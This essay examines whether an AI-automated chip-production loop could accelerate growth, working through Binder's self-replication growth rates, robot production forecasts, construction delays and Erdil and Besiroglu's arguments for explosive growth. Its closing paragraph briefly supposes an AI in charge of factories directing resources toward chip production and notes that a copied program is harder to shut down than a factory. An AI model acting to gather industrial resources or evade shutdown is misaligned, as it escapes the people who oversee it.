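Once a chip factory is running at full capacity, making more chips requires building more factories, along with the machines, mines and power plants that supply them, even if chip designs improve. In the chip production loop, AI-controlled robots would do this work, and some of the new chips would be used to train better AI. Nobody has closed this loop yet, so the evidence comes from economic models and from how fast people build things today.

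### One trip round the loop

The times below are illustrative round figures for new chip-making capacity in a Western country.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Plans, permits and materials | 6 |
| Building the chip factory | 24 |
| Installing machines and getting them to make working chips | 12 |
| Processing the first wafers | 3 |
| Packaging chips and assembling servers | 2 |
| Installation in a data centre | 1 |
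| Total | 48 |

Forethought says only that new chip factories take years to build. Ordinary factories take six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière. A chip factory also needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work. A wafer then spends about 90 days in an advanced factory, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

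Meanwhile, someone has to build a data centre and connect it to the grid. TeraWulf's data centre in Kentucky isn't due to be finished until 2028, and the grid connection may take longer. Binder notes that a large transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years because of the backlog of orders. If the connection took five years, finished chips would sit unused for one of those years.

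Completing this cycle once takes four years, so its generation time, in Ord's terms, is very long. A developer that trains a new model every three months could train 16 models in that time.

### How fast industry could copy itself

If AI and robots did all the work, industry could grow only as fast as its factories, machines and power plants could produce more of themselves. Binder calculates that speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. He adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.

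In an imaginary economy with one industry, producing $1 of goods a year requires 70 cents' worth of buildings and machines. Each year, 50 cents goes to materials and energy and 8 cents to replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves 42 cents to invest. Since 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6, capacity grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, and output doubles in about 14 months.

With many industries, the equation is

x = Ux + Wx + gKx

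Here x lists the output of each industry. U is a table of the goods each industry uses up, W the goods that replace worn-out capital, and K the capital each industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate, g, that all the industries can sustain together. Only one mix of industries achieves that rate. In that mix, construction would make up about 20 per cent of output, compared with 5 per cent in the United States today, and machinery 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent.

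Binder revised his results in May 2026 with more realistic figures for robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. Each row below adds something to the row above. "Wartime hours" means factories run day and night but still stop for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, current hours | Growth rate, wartime hours | Doubling time, wartime hours |
|---|---|---|---|
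| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

These are continuous rates, so 0.59 means output grows by 80 per cent in a year. The result also holds outside America. With less detailed tables, the free-labour rate is 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France.

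The price of robots matters little. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot that works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy, so making both ten times as expensive lowers the wartime rate from 0.79 to 0.46. The computing needed to match a human worker is much less certain than the cost of the robot, because estimates of the human brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000.

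Consumption affects the growth rate more than anything else in the table. In Binder's example, a planner weighs present consumption against future growth, and the resulting consumption nearly halves the growth rate. Countries or companies in a race might consume much less and so grow faster.

Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion remain. If nuclear power replaced fossil fuels, the rate would be 0.50 instead of 0.79. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, it would be 0.45, but four hours of storage wouldn't power a factory overnight.

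The calculation assumes that AI can already do all the work. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Introducing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, but the calculation is an answer to people who accept full automation and still expect growth of a few per cent a year.

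Davidson and Hadshar (2025) similarly estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that fully automated factories could replicate themselves about once a year with current physical technology. They also describe an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, and a later one, in which machines build things on a molecular scale. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that output could eventually double every week. Binder's figures are better evidence for the next decade because they describe existing production methods.

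### Getting there from today's economy

The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), Binder works out the quickest way to shift production toward machines without lowering anyone's living standards. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them now. Energy output grows much more slowly, because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. If the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output takes 4.3 years to double, then 2.3 years to double again.

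Davidson and Hadshar are more optimistic about the early years. They argue that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots take over the work. If that took four years and energy output only doubled in that time, each unit of output would have to use a fifth as much energy as today. Good management might save a lot of energy, but probably not four-fifths of what steel or cement production uses.

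Binder also gives a simple model that shows how little the initial investment matters. Suppose investors put a share i of national output into an automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it produces. If it needs capital worth three years of national output to match the rest of the economy, it gets there after

T = ln(1 + 3g/i) ÷ g years

If g is 0.6, T is 4.5 years when i is 13 per cent and 12.5 years when i is 0.1 per cent. Investors who put in 1/130 as much money wait less than three times as long, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than their contributions.

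### When twice as many robots build twice as much

If 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 robots and the factories they work in, then 2,000 robots with twice the materials can build 2,000 more. This is why Forethought considers chip production the loop most likely to accelerate. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this loop would accelerate by itself, and 90 per cent with software and chip technology included. Both estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

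Copying alone gives only steady exponential growth, though. If every robot builds one more each year, the number doubles each year, but the growth rate stays the same. The elasticity discussed earlier is then exactly 1. Growth accelerates only if robots or AI also improve the technology so that the next generation copies itself faster. Even a small improvement is enough, as long as nothing else gets scarcer. In software research, by contrast, AI must overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas before progress can accelerate.

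Scarce inputs push the elasticity of output with respect to robots and factories below 1. If land and other fixed inputs account for a tenth of production, doubling the robots and factories multiplies output by only 2^0.9 ≈ 1.87. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two then take 12.9 and 13.8 months, unless technology improves enough to compensate.

Most metals don't seem scarce enough to prevent the first few doublings. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 1.4 times as much mining capital for each tonne of iron, and 3.3 times as much for copper. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Dysprosium, which strengthens the magnets in motors that run hot, is harder to replace because the alternatives are much weaker magnets or bulkier motors. At ten times present output, each tonne of dysprosium would take about seven times as much mining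 capital.

Land is plentiful, but much less of it has a grid connection and permission to build. Local opposition stopped some American data-centre projects in early 2026, and more robots would not have prevented that. Forethought expects countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules, to play a larger part in this loop than in the software loop.

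For chips, the strongest objection is the need for specialised equipment. If a chip factory needs one of ASML's lithography machines for every thousand wafers it prints in a week, doubling the number of construction robots won't produce more chips until ASML makes more machines. ASML needs more from its suppliers, who need more specialised tools. Given enough time, robots could copy the whole chain, but each firm has to expand before the next one can. Binder's tables are too coarse to show this. They also describe American production, while the most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and his model treats the United States as an economy without trade.

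Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine using all the sun's energy. At one doubling a year, the increase on Earth would take about 17 years. Sunlight reaching Earth carries an estimated thousand times as much energy as people use, according to a review of explosive growth by two researchers at Epoch AI. Without more efficient chips, a 100,000-fold increase would therefore require capturing all of that sunlight and raising AI's share of energy use a hundredfold. The practical limit is surely much lower.

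### Robots in 2026

Robots that can do most physical work don't exist yet, and the most versatile kind is still rare. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and how fast it was growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
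| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids look like the fastest-growing type of robot, but they can't do much useful work, so customers buy most of them for research or marketing. Robot software is improving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. In the ENPIRE experiments, robots learned to put pins into holes. Installing a wafer-processing machine involves hundreds of less repetitive jobs, and a mistake in any of them could cost far more than a bent pin.

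Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became good at most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if they expanded aggressively. The main shortage would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry buys reducers.

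These forecasts assume that people manage the expansion. Past emergencies suggest that the pace could rise considerably, but within limits. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years.

The number of robots may not limit the chip loop for long. Binder counts a robot that works around the clock as about four full-time workers, so 3 million robots could do the work of 12 million people. Denain and Rivière estimate that building factories that can make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers. If robots had the skills to build chip factories, one year's production would be far more than enough. The bottleneck is the robots' skill, much of which depends on the software loop and on physical practice.

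### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times the current rate. They give about even odds that automation will become widespread and explosive growth will follow by 2100.

Their argument from increasing returns resembles the condition for the software loop. Let d be the number of times output doubles when all the inputs that people can accumulate double, including AI workers. Let q be the number of times productivity doubles when research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when

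d + q > 1

An estimate for the American economy puts q at about 0.32, so d has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. In the example where land and other fixed inputs account for a tenth of production, d is 0.9, well above that threshold. If d were 0.6, growth would fade. Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence on present economies suggests a d well above 0.68, but those economies haven't yet run into the scarcities that very fast growth might cause.

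They also show that explosive growth doesn't require new ideas. If an AI worker needs $15,000 worth of computing, an economy that invests at least a fifth of its output grows by more than 30 per cent a year. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which Binder includes.

Partial automation could produce a large but temporary jump. Suppose that making something takes ten steps of equal length, and AI makes nine of them instant. Production is then ten times as fast, or 100 times as fast if the workers from those nine steps all help with the last one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output would rise only eightfold if people still had to do a quarter of the tasks and the tasks depended on each other more strongly. An eightfold rise over five years would be explosive growth of about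 52 per cent a year, but over 20 years it would be about 11 per cent a year.

They consider many objections and judge that most are unlikely to prevent explosive growth:

- Governments may restrict AI, but they would have to keep this up for decades, against strong economic and military incentives. Britain banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated the bans.
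- Land, energy or physical capital may run short. They see room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, and note that China's economy has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year.
- Automation may spread slowly because some tasks, such as general physical work, need far more computing or data. But they expect the last tasks to bring the largest gains, because these remove the last bottlenecks.
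- People may not trust AI to work unsupervised, which would have much the same effect as tasks that AI can't do.

Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, it can be likely that at least one is. If there were six independent objections, each with a 15 per cent chance of being right, that likelihood would be 62 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections aren't independent, because several depend on how easily one kind of work can replace another.

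Regulation seems a more serious obstacle for chips than for the economy as a whole. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a handful of governments could delay the self-improvement loop. Spinning machines were easier to spread, because smugglers could carry the plans and any competent workshop could build one. Binder argues that regulation would lead factories to move to the next state or country. That works for robot factories, but a country without access to ASML's machines would have to reinvent them before it could make advanced chips.

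Other economists stress "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links restrain explosive growth.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good answer if most people could learn the remaining task. If the task is aligning the mirrors in a lithography machine, a former lorry driver would need years of training before being much help.

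### Could AI build faster?

AI could shorten construction, which is one reply to the usual objection that this loop is strong in the long run but too slow to start an acceleration. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while similar projects in the West take years. Since the same company builds factories in both places, most of the difference probably comes from permits, suppliers and organisation rather than physical limits.

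Binder's third part assumes that AI removes all the time spent on regulation, builds as fast as the best current projects, and cuts the time for commissioning and for processing wafers to about a third. In the 48-month example, this shortens plans and materials from six months to one, the building from 24 to six, and commissioning from 12 to four. Wafers, servers and installation take one month each, for a total of 14 months.

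The benefit depends on how the delay interacts with growth. If machinery produces its own value in new capital at a rate a, and the new capital comes into use after a delay τ (tau), the growth rate g satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ)

Builders buy materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. With a at 0.8 for present machinery, the doubling times are:

| Construction time | Present machinery | Machinery twice as productive |
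|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 14 months | 14.5 months | 8.9 months |
| 48 months | 22.1 months | 15.4 months |

Cutting construction time from four years to 14 months speeds up industrial growth slightly more than doubling the productivity of all machinery does. Binder estimates that industry could double every four to eight months with faster construction and several other changes that need no new technology.

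He gets part of that speed by returning to old methods. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, but if robot labour is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery may copy itself faster than a modern one. This works for steel but not for AI chips, which could not be made with 1947 methods.

Some delays have physical causes. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of chips that work. Permits also cause delays, since an AI can fill in the forms in an afternoon but can't make a planning authority approve them.

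Timing is a bigger problem. The first automated chip factories need capable robots, and manufacturers need time to build factories to make those robots. If good enough robots appeared at the end of 2027, large numbers would be at work around 2030. Even if a chip factory took only 14 months to build, the first extra chips would arrive in 2031 or later. By then the software loop would probably have either accelerated sharply or slowed down.

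Forethought describes two scenarios. In the rapid one, software improves enormously within months, and the improved AI then shortens the delays in making chips, so the physical loop takes over before software progress slows. In the gradual one, improvements in software and chip technology are too weak to drive an acceleration. Physical expansion then begins at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time. Chip production could therefore start an acceleration without the other two, though the acceleration would begin slowly.

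### More chips for AI research

Even a successful physical loop might not speed up the growth of AI computing at first. The world's stock of AI computing power already doubles about every seven months, so an automated industry that doubled once a year would grow more slowly. AI computing can grow this fast now because it takes a larger share of the economy each year. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and chips don't improve, that share rises tenfold in two years, which can't go on for long. In an industry that doubles each year, the same tenfold rise takes about 4.6 years.

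The physical loop therefore helps mainly by letting present growth continue, which can matter a great deal. In the worked example where steady growth in compute sustains software progress at four times that rate, compute that doubled every year would keep algorithmic efficiency doubling every three months. This result assumes that AI does all the research and that AI research keeps its share of compute.

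An industrial explosion might put little of its output into improving AI. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output, because the planner aims to expand industry rather than improve AI, and that share is enough to control the robots and do the office work. People who owned the factories might want houses, consumer goods or weapons instead.

An AI in charge of the factories could prioritise chip production, but it would need the cooperation of many companies, ranging from mines to lens makers. Money might not be the main difficulty. In Binder's simple model, 0.1 per cent of American output is enough to start an automated sector that matches the whole economy in about 12 years. That is roughly $30 billion a year, less than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. An AI with that budget would still need land, permits, and suppliers willing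 to sell it their best machines, and people could shut down a half-built factory far more easily than a program that has been copied.
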